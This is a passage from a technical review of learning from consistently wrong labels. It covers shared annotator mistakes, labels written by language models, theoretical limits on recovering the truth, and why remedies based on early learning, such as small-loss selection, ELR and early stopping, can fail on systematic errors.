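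A network can learn an error early and still lose little accuracy, because the error matters only on test inputs to which it applies. Many of the wrong web pictures under "ladybug" show flies and other insects that belong to none of the 100 classes in Mini-ImageNet. A network that calls every small insect a ladybug has learned a false rule, but the test set contains few pictures of other small insects for it to mislabel. Random flips, by contrast, put the label "ladybug" on dogs and buses, which do appear in the test set.

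A web picture with the wrong label also usually resembles the class it is filed under, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is why networks tolerate such errors better than random flips. For example, a network can still learn a good deal about what a Honda Civic looks like from a side view of a Honda Accord labelled "Honda Civic".

The gap between peak and final accuracy therefore measures how much accuracy early stopping could save, not how much harm the errors do. Real errors were probably so much worse than random flips in NoiseBench because the new articles contain the same kinds of names that the annotators had mislabelled. Any false rules the models had learned would then lead to wrong predictions on the test.

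### Hard inputs and shared mistakes

Errors can depend on the input for two reasons. Some inputs, such as a blurred photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, are hard to classify, so annotators disagree about them. Other inputs mislead all annotators in the same way. A vote among more annotators usually corrects the first kind of error, because the wrong answers vary and the true label stays the most common, but no vote can correct an error that all annotators share.

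Three workers labelled every image in CIFAR-10N, so their mistakes can be compared. All three were right on 59.8% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every image, that figure would have been about 56%, so the mistakes were mildly concentrated on some images. All three gave the same answer on 60.3% of the images, which means they agreed on the same wrong label for only about 0.5%. A majority vote halved the error rate, from about 18% to 9%.

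Most mistakes in CIFAR-10N thus vary between annotators, and much of early learning should survive them. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, ELR, which holds a network to its early predictions, did 0.5 to 1.6 points better with the human labels than with class-matched synthetic ones. That would be very unlikely if those early predictions had followed the annotators' mistakes.

Workers made the same mistakes more often in the 100-class version. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, their most common label was wrong. In a trial run, combining three workers' labels removed fewer errors than it did for CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to workers' lack of biology knowledge, and mention that workers often confused aquatic mammals with fish. Bai and colleagues introduced a similar error deliberately in their experiment by labelling whales as fish.

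Crowd workers also shared many errors in NoiseBench. The second row of its table shows the result of an idealized vote that uses the correct label whenever at least one worker gave it. This vote still left 15.3% of the labels wrong, compared with 36.6% for an ordinary majority vote. No method that chooses among these workers' answers could remove the remaining errors, nearly 60% of which were names that nobody had marked. Some of these omissions may come from inattention, which can lead several workers to miss the same name without sharing a false belief.

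A model trained on correct labels can also help tell the two apart, because it will still make mistakes on inputs that are inherently hard. Models trained on NoiseBench's real errors often missed organizations and miscellaneous names, but so did the model trained on correct labels. The models trained on real errors also often marked organizations as locations, which the model trained on correct labels did not do. Merdjanovska and colleagues conclude that the missed names are inherently difficult to recognize, whereas the confusion of organizations with locations comes from the annotators.

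Annotators sometimes appear mistaken because they are answering a different question. CIFAR-100 contains pictures of a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". A clearer case is the German part of NoiseBench, where the original expert labels differ from a later revision mainly in the miscellaneous class. The revisers removed adjectives formed from names (like "Parisian" from "Paris") from that class. Merdjanovska and colleagues note that this could count as a change of guidelines instead of a correction of errors.

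The distinction makes no difference to a network. The original experts followed one consistent rule, g, and the revised labels define another, f\*. When judged by the revised labels, a model trained on them was correct for about 77% of the names it marked as miscellaneous, compared with about 13% for a model trained on the original labels. Overall F1 was 90.2 for the first model and 79.0 for the second, although the revision changed only 16.2% of the labels. As with the English labels, the model fitted the original German labels from the first epoch.

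Difficulty can also produce consistent errors if the annotator always resolves it in the same way. Chen and colleagues built such an annotator from a network trained on correct labels. They averaged its predictions over training, selected the images with the highest probability for a wrong class, and relabelled them as that class. Networks fitted these errors more easily than random flips and reached a lower peak in accuracy. Accuracy still peaked before the networks had fitted all the labels, so early learning was weaker but not absent. On handwritten digits, however, accuracy began to fall very early in training. Human annotators are less consistent on hard inputs than this artificial one, so the result probably overstates the harm from difficulty alone.

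### Labels written by language models

Language models now do much of the labelling people used to do, and their errors are not random flips either. In NoiseBench, GPT-3.5's labels showed the largest gap between real and class-matched errors, at six points.

*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined labels for SemEval, a set of texts sorted by semantic relationship. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight language model, got about half of them wrong. Its error rate varied widely between classes, and its wrong answers tended to be related to the right ones. Three language models had similar tables of class confusions, but those tables do not show whether the models made mistakes on the same texts, which would be stronger evidence of a shared rule. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph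 Data* (2025) uses language models as stand-ins for human annotators and cites earlier findings that the models share systematic biases with people and overgeneralize as people do.

Newer models make fewer labelling mistakes, but those mistakes still hurt the performance of smaller models trained on their labels. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B to label the names in four collections of text, and error rates ranged from 15% to 40%. The table gives F1 on correctly labelled test text.

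| Collection | Language model itself | Smaller model, trained on its labels | Smaller model, trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 66.2 | 65.5 | 82.0 |
| NoiseBench | 83.5 | 84.4 | 94.8 |
| BC5CDR (diseases and chemicals) | 74.2 | 71.2 | 85.4 |
| Wikigold | 73.4 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

The smaller models scored within about three points of the model that labelled their data. If the errors had been random flips, the smaller models should have done much better than that model, because random flips at such rates lowered scores by only a few points in the original NoiseBench experiments. We would expect similar scores if the errors followed rules that the smaller models could learn, though similar scores don't prove that the smaller models made the same mistakes.

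Those rules depend on the instructions as well as the model. On the NoiseBench sentences, 50% of GPT-OSS-120B's errors were names put in the wrong class under one prompt, compared with 29% under another. With a third, basic prompt, the most common error was marking words that were not names. Changing the prompt halfway through a labelling project may therefore change the rater rule too.

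## Can any training method recover the truth from consistently wrong labels?

A model trained on consistently wrong labels may fail because its training method doesn't use information the labels contain about the correct answers, or because the labels don't contain that information. A better method can help only in the first case.

### Two worlds with the same labels

In the earlier example of 10,000 photographs, annotators label all 200 hairless cats "dog". This could happen because f\* is the true rule and the annotators apply g by mistake, or because g is the true rule and they make no mistakes. The photographs and labels are identical in both cases, so any algorithm that trains on them produces the same classifier. The second case seems absurd only because we already know that a hairless cat is a cat, and that knowledge is not in the labels.

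Suppose this classifier answers "dog" for a share p of the 200 disputed photographs. Its error rate on them is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second. These rates add up to 1, so in at least one world it gets at least half of the disputed photographs wrong, which is at least 1% of all photographs. More photographs labelled by the same annotators don't change the sum. A held-out set doesn't help either if the same annotators labelled it.

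The argument also applies to stopping times, even though early stopping recovered f\* in the linear model with a weak trait. That model predicted the true label for the mislabelled inputs until about t = 8 and the raters' label afterwards. If the raters were right, the model would train in the same way and be wrong about those inputs until about t = 8. The labels are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to decide whether to stop before or after that point. Anyone who stops early is assuming that the model learns the true rule faster than the raters' rule.

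Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable if different values would produce the same data. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) points out that different combinations of true rule and flip probability can produce the same label frequencies for every input. This can happen even when the errors depend only on the class, a problem that both *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) and *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) analyse. For example, suppose 60% of the labels on some kind of photograph are "cat". If there are no errors, "cat" is the better answer. If annotators call 40% of all dogs cats and never mislabel a cat, the true probability of "cat" is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or one third, so "dog" is the better answer.

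The standard remedy for class-conditional noise is to estimate the flip probabilities from anchor points, which are inputs whose true class is certain. If 40% of the photographs that certainly show dogs are labelled "cat", then the flip probability is 40% for all dog photographs. When the flip probability varies with the input, a rate measured on one kind of dog can't be used to estimate the rate for another kind.

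### How much error an adversary needs

Theorists have long proved that learning is impossible by constructing pairs of situations that no learner can tell apart. Diochnos works through a classic case by Kearns and Li. A learner must achieve an error rate below 2%, and a rare input v makes up exactly 2% of the data. Two candidate rules disagree only about v. An adversary controls a random share of the training examples and replaces each with v and the wrong label. If this share is 0.02/1.02, or about 1.96%, then v appears equally often with each label, whichever rule is true. No learner can then guarantee the required accuracy, however many examples it has.

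An adversary is much weaker if it can change only labels, and only on examples picked by a coin toss. Diochnos gives a theorem by Sloan for this case, which assumes a finite set of candidate rules that includes the true one. If the coin picks fewer than half of the examples, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels still leads to the truth, and the sample size that suffices for random flips is also enough here. The adversary can mislabel every hairless cat the coin picks, but the coin picks fewer than half of them.

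The adversary becomes dangerous again if it can choose which examples to mislabel. Diochnos shows that it then needs to mislabel only slightly more than half of the examples in a region to make the learner wrong about the whole region. With 200 hairless cats, 101 wrong labels would be enough. That is about 1% of all labels, and it would produce an error rate of 2%. Annotators with a shared misconception have the same effect without hostile intent, because the trait determines which examples they mislabel.

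### When the best classifier survives

Many instance-dependent errors leave enough information in the labels to recover the truth. Menon and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the best classifier stays the same if, for each input, the flip probability is equal for both classes and below one half. Suppose that this probability is 2% for ordinary photographs, 45% for blurred ones and 60% for hairless animals. With enough data, the best classifier for the given labels is right about the ordinary and blurred photographs and wrong about the hairless animals.

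More data makes a learner more accurate on the blurred photographs but less accurate on the hairless cats. A majority vote over 11 labels for hairless cats is wrong about 75% of the time, and a vote over 101 labels is wrong about 98% of the time.

Menon and colleagues also tested label errors whose probability was 50% on the boundary between two classes and fell with distance from it. They trained the Isotron, a general algorithm that learns a linear score and the curve that converts it into a probability, on 5,000 such labels. It then gave the true label for 99.46% of new points.

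This works only for decisions with a threshold of one half. Suppose a clinic wants to recall every patient whose probability of disease is above 10%. If one type of scan is mislabeled 20% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease, the matching threshold for the given labels under Menon and colleagues' formula is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 26%. For a type of scan with 40% wrong labels, it is 42%. The clinic would therefore have to know the flip probability for each type.

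The condition that both classes have the same flip probability also matters. If an input is a cat with probability 0.55 and annotators mislabel 20% of such cats but none of the dogs, the share of "cat" labels is 0.55 × 0.8, or 0.44. Most labels are then "dog", even though the input is more likely to be a cat. A flip probability of only 20% is enough to cause this because the true label was already uncertain.

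Labels with a wrong majority may still contain the truth for someone who knows the annotators' habits. If ρ_cat and ρ_dog are the two flip probabilities for an input, η its true probability of being a cat and η̄ the share of "cat" labels, then

η = (η̄ − ρ_dog) / (1 − ρ_cat − ρ_dog).

The next table applies this formula to data that contain both hairless cats and hairless dogs.

| Annotators' mistakes on hairless animals | Hairless cats with the label "cat" | Hairless dogs with the label "cat" | Best classifier for the given labels | If the flip probabilities are known |
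|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of cats | 70% | 0% | right about both | truth recoverable |
| 60% of cats | 40% | 0% | wrong about cats | truth recoverable |
| All cats | 0% | 0% | wrong about cats | nothing to recover |
| All cats and all dogs | 0% | 100% | wrong about both | recoverable by reversing the labels |

In the second row, any kind of hairless animal that sometimes gets the label "cat" must be a cat. In the third, the formula gives 0/0, because cats and dogs get the same label. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* requires the two flip probabilities to sum to less than 1. This condition rules out the third row but not the second, where a learner can correct for the wrong majority only if it knows the flip probabilities.

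### Relative signal strength

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, measure how much of the evidence for the right answer remains in the given labels. For two classes, their relative signal strength at an input x is

max { (η̄(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0 }.

The relative signal strength is zero if most of the given labels are wrong. If both classes have the same flip probability ρ(x) below one half, the formula reduces to 1 − 2ρ(x), the factor that also determined the first steps of training in the proofs of early learning. The relative signal strength is 0.1 for the blurred photographs above and zero for the hairless cats.

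With more classes, the measure divides the most common given label's lead over each other label by the corresponding lead among the true labels, and takes the smallest ratio. Suppose the second of three classes is certainly correct and the given labels are split 30%, 60% and 10%. The second class then leads the others by 0.3 and 0.5, but would lead both by 1 among the true labels, so the relative signal strength is 0.3.

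Zhu and colleagues then consider all problems in which at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs has a relative signal strength above some value κ. They prove two bounds on the excess error on true labels. With K classes and n examples, every learning method has, on some problem of this kind, an expected excess error of at least

(1 − 1/K) · ε + a term of order 1/(κ√n).

The first part comes from extending the two-worlds argument to K worlds. One input has probability ε, and annotators always label it 1, but its true class is a different one of the K classes in each world. Because its label is the same in every world, a learner can only guess the true class, and the guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K when the worlds are equally likely.

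The upper bound applies to the simplest possible method, which is to choose the classifier that disagrees with the fewest given labels, as if they were all correct. Its expected excess error is at most

ε + a term of order √(V/n)/κ,

apart from logarithmic factors. V measures how rich the set of available classifiers is, and the set must contain the best classifier for the given labels. The proof concedes every input with a weak signal, at a cost of at most ε. On the remaining inputs, an excess error on the given labels translates into an excess error on the true labels at most 1/κ times as large, and ordinary learning theory makes the former shrink with more data.

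This is why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal. For ten classes, the permanent parts of the two bounds are 0.9ε and ε. For two classes they are ε/2 and ε, so with 2% hairless cats, no method can guarantee less than 1% excess error, and ignoring the noise adds at most 2% in the long run. A learner could achieve the 1% by tossing a coin for each hairless cat, but it would have to know which inputs are doubtful. A nearly optimal method can therefore still be wrong about every hairless cat, because "nearly optimal" means only that no method does much better across all the cases that fit the description, including those where the annotators are right.

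The value of κ affects only how much data a learner needs. Reducing the relative signal strength from 0.9 to 0.1 makes the second term nine times as large, and offsetting that increase takes 81 times as many examples.

Zhu and colleagues estimated ε for the human labels in CIFAR-10N by training one simple classifier on the correct labels and another on the annotators' labels. They used the version of the data in which an image gets a wrong label if any of its three annotators gave one, so about 40% of the labels are wrong. Even in this version, they conjecture that the relative signal strength is zero for at most 4% of the images.

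### Excess error in proportion to the noise

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a result that seems more pessimistic. They allow different flip probabilities for the two classes and assume only that their sum never exceeds some r below 1. For the ordinary error rate, they prove that ignoring the noise gives an excess error of at most 3r, plus a term that vanishes with more data. They also prove that no method can guarantee an excess error below r/16, however much data it has.

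The lower bound again uses two worlds. With r = 0.4, a certain kind of input is a cat with probability 0.625 in the first world and 0.375 in the second. In each world, annotators mislabel 20% of the more common class for that input and none of the other. The share of "cat" labels is therefore 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 in the first world and 0.375 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.5 in the second. All other inputs look the same in both worlds. Some of them are anchor points, but these do not help because their flip probabilities need not apply to other inputs.

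Both bounds on the worst-case error are proportional to r, but they differ by a factor of 48. For r = 0.4, they are 2.5% and 120%, and the second is no restriction because the error can't exceed 100%.

These results seem to contradict each other until one compares their assumptions.

| Source | Flip probabilities allowed | Worst-case excess error with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and colleagues | Equal for both classes, below one half | none |
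| Im and Grigas | May differ, with a sum of at most r < 1 | between r/16 and 3r |
| Zhu and colleagues | Any | between (1 − 1/K)ε and ε |

Blurred photographs whose labels flip 45% of the time in each direction have r = 0.9. Im and Grigas's lower bound guarantees that some problem with r = 0.9 is unsolvable, but the blurred photographs are solvable because their majority labels are correct. In Im and Grigas's own hard case, the given labels are evenly split and the relative signal strength is zero in both worlds, so the disputed inputs belong to Zhu and colleagues' share ε. A wrong answer there adds only 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 to the error rate on those inputs, because their true labels are uncertain. A wrong answer for a hairless cat adds 1, because it is certainly a cat. Im and Grigas's assumption excludes systematic error, because a flip probability of 1 breaks their limit on the sum of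 the flip probabilities, but Zhu and colleagues' theorem covers it.

The average noise rate alone therefore determines very little. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) accounts for this with an error bound that includes the variance of the flip probability across examples. If every label has a 2% chance of being flipped, the variance is zero. If the flipped labels are instead exactly those of the hairless cats, which make up 2% of the data, the variance is about 0.02.

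All these theorems concern ideal learners that find the best-fitting classifier, usually with plenty of data. They do not describe what a network trained by gradient descent learns first. If most labels are correct on every kind of input, an ideal learner is guaranteed to reach the right answer in the end, yet the linear model with a strong trait began with the wrong one. A network may also predict f\* for a while even when no method could justify that choice from the labels.

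### Assumptions that can break the tie

A learner needs something besides the annotators' labels to choose between the two worlds. Trusted labels are the most direct help. If the learner had already narrowed the possibilities to f\* and g, a single trusted label on a hairless cat would be enough to choose between them. Without trusted labels, it must rely on assumptions about the true rule or the annotators.

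**A simpler true rule.** A preference for simple rules favours f\* over g only if data are scarce, the trait is hard to describe or the learner puts much more weight on simplicity than on fit. "Cats are cats" is simpler than "cats are cats unless they are hairless", but it does not fit the labels without a list of exceptions. Listing which 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong takes about 1,400 bits. If the clause about hairlessness takes fewer bits, g gives the shorter description of the labels. With 100,000 photographs at the same error rate, the list grows to about 14,000 bits, while the clause stays the same length.

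The learner could instead describe the annotators' mistake as a rule. It would then have to specify both f\* and g, which generally takes longer than specifying g and adding that the annotators are always right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found the same difficulty in inferring what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. The simplest explanations include degenerate ones, such as a person who always wants to do exactly what they are doing. For every reasonable explanation, there is another of similar complexity with the opposite goals. The counterpart for labels is that the annotators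 always reverse the truth, so g is always wrong.

Part of their argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about people that it cannot derive from behaviour alone.

A preference for simplicity can also lead a learner to the wrong rule when the true one has exceptions. "Animals with fins that live in the sea are fish" is simpler than the correct rule, so a learner with a strong enough preference would overrule annotators who correctly label whales as mammals.

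A training method can correct consistently wrong labels if it groups similar inputs, every group has one true label, and most labels in each group are right. For example, if hairless cats are labeled "dog" but fall in the same group as furry cats, a majority vote within the group can correct their labels. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) uses a related idea, a causal model in which the true class helps to produce the input, so that the inputs themselves carry information about the classes. Both ideas depend on the grouping. If hairless cats form a group of their own, every label in it is "dog" and the vote can't correct them. If a group contains a rare kind of input that belongs to another class, the vote replaces correct labels with wrong ones.

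*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that, with C classes, its statistical model can identify the true labels if each example has at least 2C − 1 noisy labels, or 19 for ten classes. Few data sets have that many, so the method adds labels from each example's nearest neighbours, which introduces a grouping assumption. If a hairless cat's neighbours are other hairless cats with the same wrong label, the added labels repeat the mistake.

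**Independent or better-informed annotators.** Asking more people has the same weakness. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states that, in its model, several annotators' labels can correct one another only if the errors come from inattention and not from biases related to the content. If annotators share a bias, treating their agreement as evidence leads to great confidence in the wrong answer.

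When most annotators are wrong, their predictions of each other's answers can sometimes reveal the right one. Many people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, proves that methods which pick the most popular answer can fail on such questions even after correcting for confidence. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* proposes asking people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. If 65% say that Philadelphia is the capital but people predict on average that 75% will, the method concludes that it isn't. This works because those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to be wrong. The predictions don't help if nobody knows the right answer.

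**Knowledge from pretraining.** Zhu and colleagues took features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the noisy labels as if they were correct. On CIFAR-100N, where 40% of the human labels are wrong, it reached 83.17% accuracy, compared with 73.79% for the best of four methods designed for noisy labels. On the CIFAR-10N labels with about the same error rate, it reached 95.71%, slightly below the best rival's 96.34%. The method assumes that the true rule is easy to express in the pretrained features and the errors are not. This assumption suits scattered mistakes, but hairless cats may form a distinct group in good features, which would make g easier to learn. Bai and colleagues found that their pretrained networks fitted subclass errors faster than networks trained from scratch.

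Pretraining breaks the tie in favour of f\* only if it also provides information about the disputed labels, such as captions that call hairless cats cats. It breaks the tie the wrong way if the caption writers shared the annotators' misconception, or if the annotators were right and the captions wrong.

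## Do remedies built on early learning still work?

Many remedies for label noise rely on a network's early predictions being more accurate than its training labels. They use those predictions to select examples, restrain later training or decide when to stop. These remedies usually work for random flips. But if the network learns a systematic error early, its early predictions are wrong on exactly the inputs whose labels need correcting.

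### Small-loss selection

Small-loss selection starts with a short period of ordinary training. It then continues training on only the examples with the lowest losses, choosing them again as the network improves. In Co-teaching, a well-known version, two networks train side by side, and each learns from the examples that have a low loss for the other.

Han and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*. At the end of the first stage of training, every clean example in their model has a loss of at most log 2 (about 0.69), and every mislabelled example has a loss of at least log 2. The loss equals log 2 when the network gives the label a probability of one half, so with two classes, a threshold at log 2 keeps the examples whose label matches the network's prediction. This separates right from wrong labels perfectly because the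 network in the theorem predicts the true class of every training example at that point in training.

Suppose instead that the network has already learned to classify hairless cats as dogs. A hairless cat labelled "dog" has a loss below log 2, so the method keeps it. If annotators labelled a few hairless cats correctly, those examples have a loss above log 2, so the method discards them. After selection, a larger share of the hairless cats is mislabelled than in the original data.

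Ranking inputs by loss can sometimes work where the threshold fails. In the linear model with a strong trait (κ = 4), the mislabelled inputs have the highest loss after t ≈ 0.9, because the growing class signal opposes the raters' label. Discarding the 10% of inputs with the highest losses would then remove exactly the wrong labels, even though the model still predicts them. At t = 0.5, however, the loss is 0.13 for the mislabelled inputs and 0.23 for the inputs without the trait, which all have correct labels, so the same rule would keep every wrong label and discard only correct ones. Success therefore depends on choosing the right moment and the right number of discards, and real data also contain difficult examples whose labels are correct.

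In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) measured how well loss separates correct from wrong labels. They used 45,000 training images with 40% wrong labels, so a random selection of images would have 60% correct labels.

| Data and errors | Correct labels among the 10,000 lowest losses | Wrong labels among the 5,000 highest losses |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 75.6% | 77.3% |
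| CIFAR-100, random flips | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 71.3% | 42.6% |

With instance-dependent errors on CIFAR-100, high loss was hardly better than chance at identifying wrong labels. These losses were measured after unusually long training runs, so ranking examples by loss earlier in training might have worked better.

Late Stopping, the paper's proposed method, instead records when the network first predicts an example's given label for several epochs in a row, and discards the examples that take longest. On the same CIFAR-100 data, this raised the two figures to 89.3% and 91.8%. The method still relies on the network learning wrong labels late. The wrong labels it missed tended to be on images that resembled common members of the wrong class. In a test with random flips, these images had an average loss rank of about 23,700 with their wrong labels and 29,500 with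 the correct ones, so the wrong labels were easier for the network to learn.

### Early-learning regularization

Early-learning regularization, or ELR, keeps every example but weakens the effect of labels that contradict the network's earlier predictions. For each example, it stores a target t, which is a running average of the network's output probabilities p:

new target = β · old target + (1 − β) · current output,

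where β is between 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues then minimize

cross-entropy + (λ/n) Σ log(1 − ⟨p, t⟩).

The inner product ⟨p, t⟩ multiplies the output and the target for each class and sums the results, and λ sets the regularizer's strength. The second term falls as the output moves towards the target, whatever the given label is.

Let p now be the probability of "cat" in a problem with two classes, and let y be 1 if the given label is "cat" and 0 if it is "dog". Cross-entropy contributes p − y to the gradient for the "cat" output. If the target equals the current output, Liu and colleagues' formula for the regularizer's contribution simplifies to λ(½ − p). Gradient descent lowers p when the sum of these contributions is positive and raises it when the sum is negative. The table uses λ = 3.

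| Example | Output and target for "cat" | Cross-entropy | Regularizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry cat labelled "dog" by chance | 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Hairless cat labelled "dog", error learned early | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| Hairless cat labelled "cat", error learned early | 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

The regularizer cancels the effect of the furry cat's wrong label, as intended. But for the hairless cat labelled "dog", it makes the push towards the wrong answer 5.5 times as strong as under cross-entropy alone. It also cancels the effect of the other hairless cat's correct label.

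The effect persists as training continues. Once the network is nearly certain that the hairless cat is a dog, the cross-entropy contribution is close to zero, but the regularizer still contributes about 1.5. Liu and colleagues designed the regularizer to keep clean examples influential after the network had fitted them, but here it preserves the influence of a systematic error. They state that the method assumes the targets do not yet reflect the wrong labels early in training.

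### Stopping by accuracy on held-out labels

Early stopping usually uses accuracy on held-out examples to decide when to end training. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) asked whether the held-out labels have to be correct.

For random flips, they do not. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over C classes, then

error on noisy labels = η + (1 − Cη/(C − 1)) · error on true labels.

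With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, a network with a true error of 10% has a measured error of 45.6% on the held-out labels, and one with a true error of 20% has a measured error of 51.1%. Both measured errors are too high, but the better network still has the lower one. The ranking stays correct for any η below (C − 1)/C, which is 90% with ten classes.

Toner and Storkey also prove that no other kind of noise gives this guarantee for every set of candidate models. When they used labels with 42% pair-flip noise to choose the depth of a decision tree, the chosen tree was 18 percentage points less accurate than the tree with the best depth. Neural networks did much better. Across ten noisy data sets and six loss functions, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training matched or beat using correct labels in 93% of cases, allowing for variation between three runs. The two methods gave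 different results as soon as the true label was no longer the most common one.

A network that repeats the raters' mistakes can score higher than a correct one on held-out labels from the same raters. Suppose the raters mislabel all 200 hairless cats in a held-out set of 10,000 animal photographs. A network that labels every photograph correctly scores 98% against their labels, while one that differs only in repeating their mistake scores 100%.

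Choosing when to stop training has the same problem. With a weak trait (κ = 1), the linear model is right about every input until t ≈ 8. Its accuracy on the raters' labels is 90% before that point and 100% afterwards, so stopping when this accuracy is highest selects a model that has learned the error. Trusted labels would select an earlier stopping time. With a strong trait (κ of 2 or more), they would not help, because the model is wrong from the start. This may be why using correctly labelled images for early stopping did not close the gap in Xu and colleagues' medical experiments.

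### Stopping without held-out labels

Some newer early-stopping rules use no held-out data. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2024) propose one called Label Wave in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*. It counts how many training examples receive a different prediction from one epoch to the next. This number falls while the network learns shared patterns and rises when the network begins to fit individual wrong labels, which disturbs its other predictions. Label Wave smooths the count over several epochs and stops training at the first minimum.

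The rule stops training close to the best moment under many kinds of noise. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent errors, it chose a network with 76.8% accuracy, compared with 77.7% at the best possible moment. With 80% instance-dependent errors, the figures were 20.1% and 20.6%, so the rule still stopped close to the best moment, but accuracy was poor throughout training.

Label Wave also needs a phase in which fitting wrong labels disturbs other predictions. According to the paper, the rule does not apply when there is little or no label noise, because this phase may not occur. A small systematic error that the network learns early might not produce such a phase either. If a minimum did appear, it would come at the same epoch whether the raters were right or wrong, because the training run would be identical.

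Despite its name, *Instance-Dependent Early Stopping* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to save computation rather than a remedy for label noise. The method skips the gradient calculation for an example when its loss has nearly stopped changing or is changing at a steady rate. It compares the losses L from three successive epochs and skips the example if

|Lₜ − 2Lₜ₋₁ + Lₜ₋₂| < δ,

where δ is a small threshold. With 20% or 40% wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no example met this condition before accuracy peaked, so the results were identical to those of ordinary training. With 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-100, the method saved 11% to 14% of the computation and accuracy hardly changed. The condition concerns the stability of the loss and not the correctness of the label, so an error that the network learned early could also meet it.

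### Rare and frequent inputs

Remedies for label noise can also treat correctly labelled groups unequally. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Yang Liu, 2021) analysed this for inputs that appear l times in the training data, each time with an independently drawn label. The repeated inputs can also stand for very similar photographs. A network that memorizes the l labels predicts each label as often as it appears among them.

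Loss correction, one of the remedies in the analysis, uses known flip probabilities to undo the average effect of the noise. If both classes have the same flip probability, below one half, the correction moves the network towards each input's majority label, which reduces the error if that label is right and increases it otherwise. With a flip probability of 30%, the majority label is wrong for about 16% of inputs that appear five times, but for fewer than one in 10,000 inputs that appear 101 times. Frequent inputs therefore almost always benefit, while some rare ones end up with a larger error than if the network had memorized their labels.

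Label smoothing is a more conservative remedy that mixes each label with equal probabilities for all classes. Yang Liu proves that it does better than loss correction when the majority label is wrong, but worse when the majority label is right.

These remedies do not depend on early learning, but small-loss selection has a similar bias. As *Late Stopping* points out, correctly labelled examples from rare subgroups tend to have high losses, so selection can discard them along with mislabelled ones. The training data may then lose a rare group with correct labels but keep a common group with consistently wrong ones.

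Yang Liu's analysis also assumes that label errors are independent, so extra copies of an example help because their errors vary. If raters mislabel 60% of hairless cats as dogs and the correction uses a low average noise rate, the correction moves the network towards "dog", and more photographs make that outcome more certain.

### Where the older remedies still help

Real data often contain scattered errors as well as systematic ones, and remedies built on early learning can remove many of the scattered ones. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images in the *Late Stopping* experiments. In every row, about 40% of the training labels were wrong. The CIFAR-10N row uses the noisier version of the human labels.

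| Data and errors | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Late Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random flips | 79.6% | 83.6% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent | 79.9% | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, human errors | 77.7% | 83.8% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100, random flips | 45.7% | 51.6% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent | 43.7% | 45.7% | 59.3% |

Co-teaching helped less with instance-dependent errors than with random flips, but it gained six points on the human labels, whose errors mostly vary between annotators. ELR also helped in the Label Wave experiments with 40% instance-dependent errors, raising accuracy from 80.5% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.9% to 66.9% on CIFAR-100. The tests with mislabelled subclasses showed that such gains shrink when the wrong label has a large majority within a recognizable group.

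Suppose that, in a set of 10,000 photographs, 2,000 are mislabeled by chance and another 200 are mislabeled because they show hairless cats. If small-loss selection removes 95% of the chance errors and none of the hairless-cat errors, the number of wrong labels falls from 2,200 to 300. But systematic errors then make up 67% of the wrong labels, up from 9%, and running the same method again is unlikely to remove them.

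### Trusted labels and audits

Trusted labels can reveal such errors because they come from a source that does not share the raters' misconception. The simplest approach is an audit, in which an expert relabels a random sample and compares the new labels with the raters' labels. If 2% of inputs carry the error, a sample of m inputs includes none of them with probability 0.98^m. An audit therefore needs at least 149 trusted labels for a 95% chance of including an affected input.

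One disagreement looks like an ordinary slip, so an auditor needs several to recognize a pattern.

| Share of inputs with the error | Labels needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Labels needed for a 95% chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|
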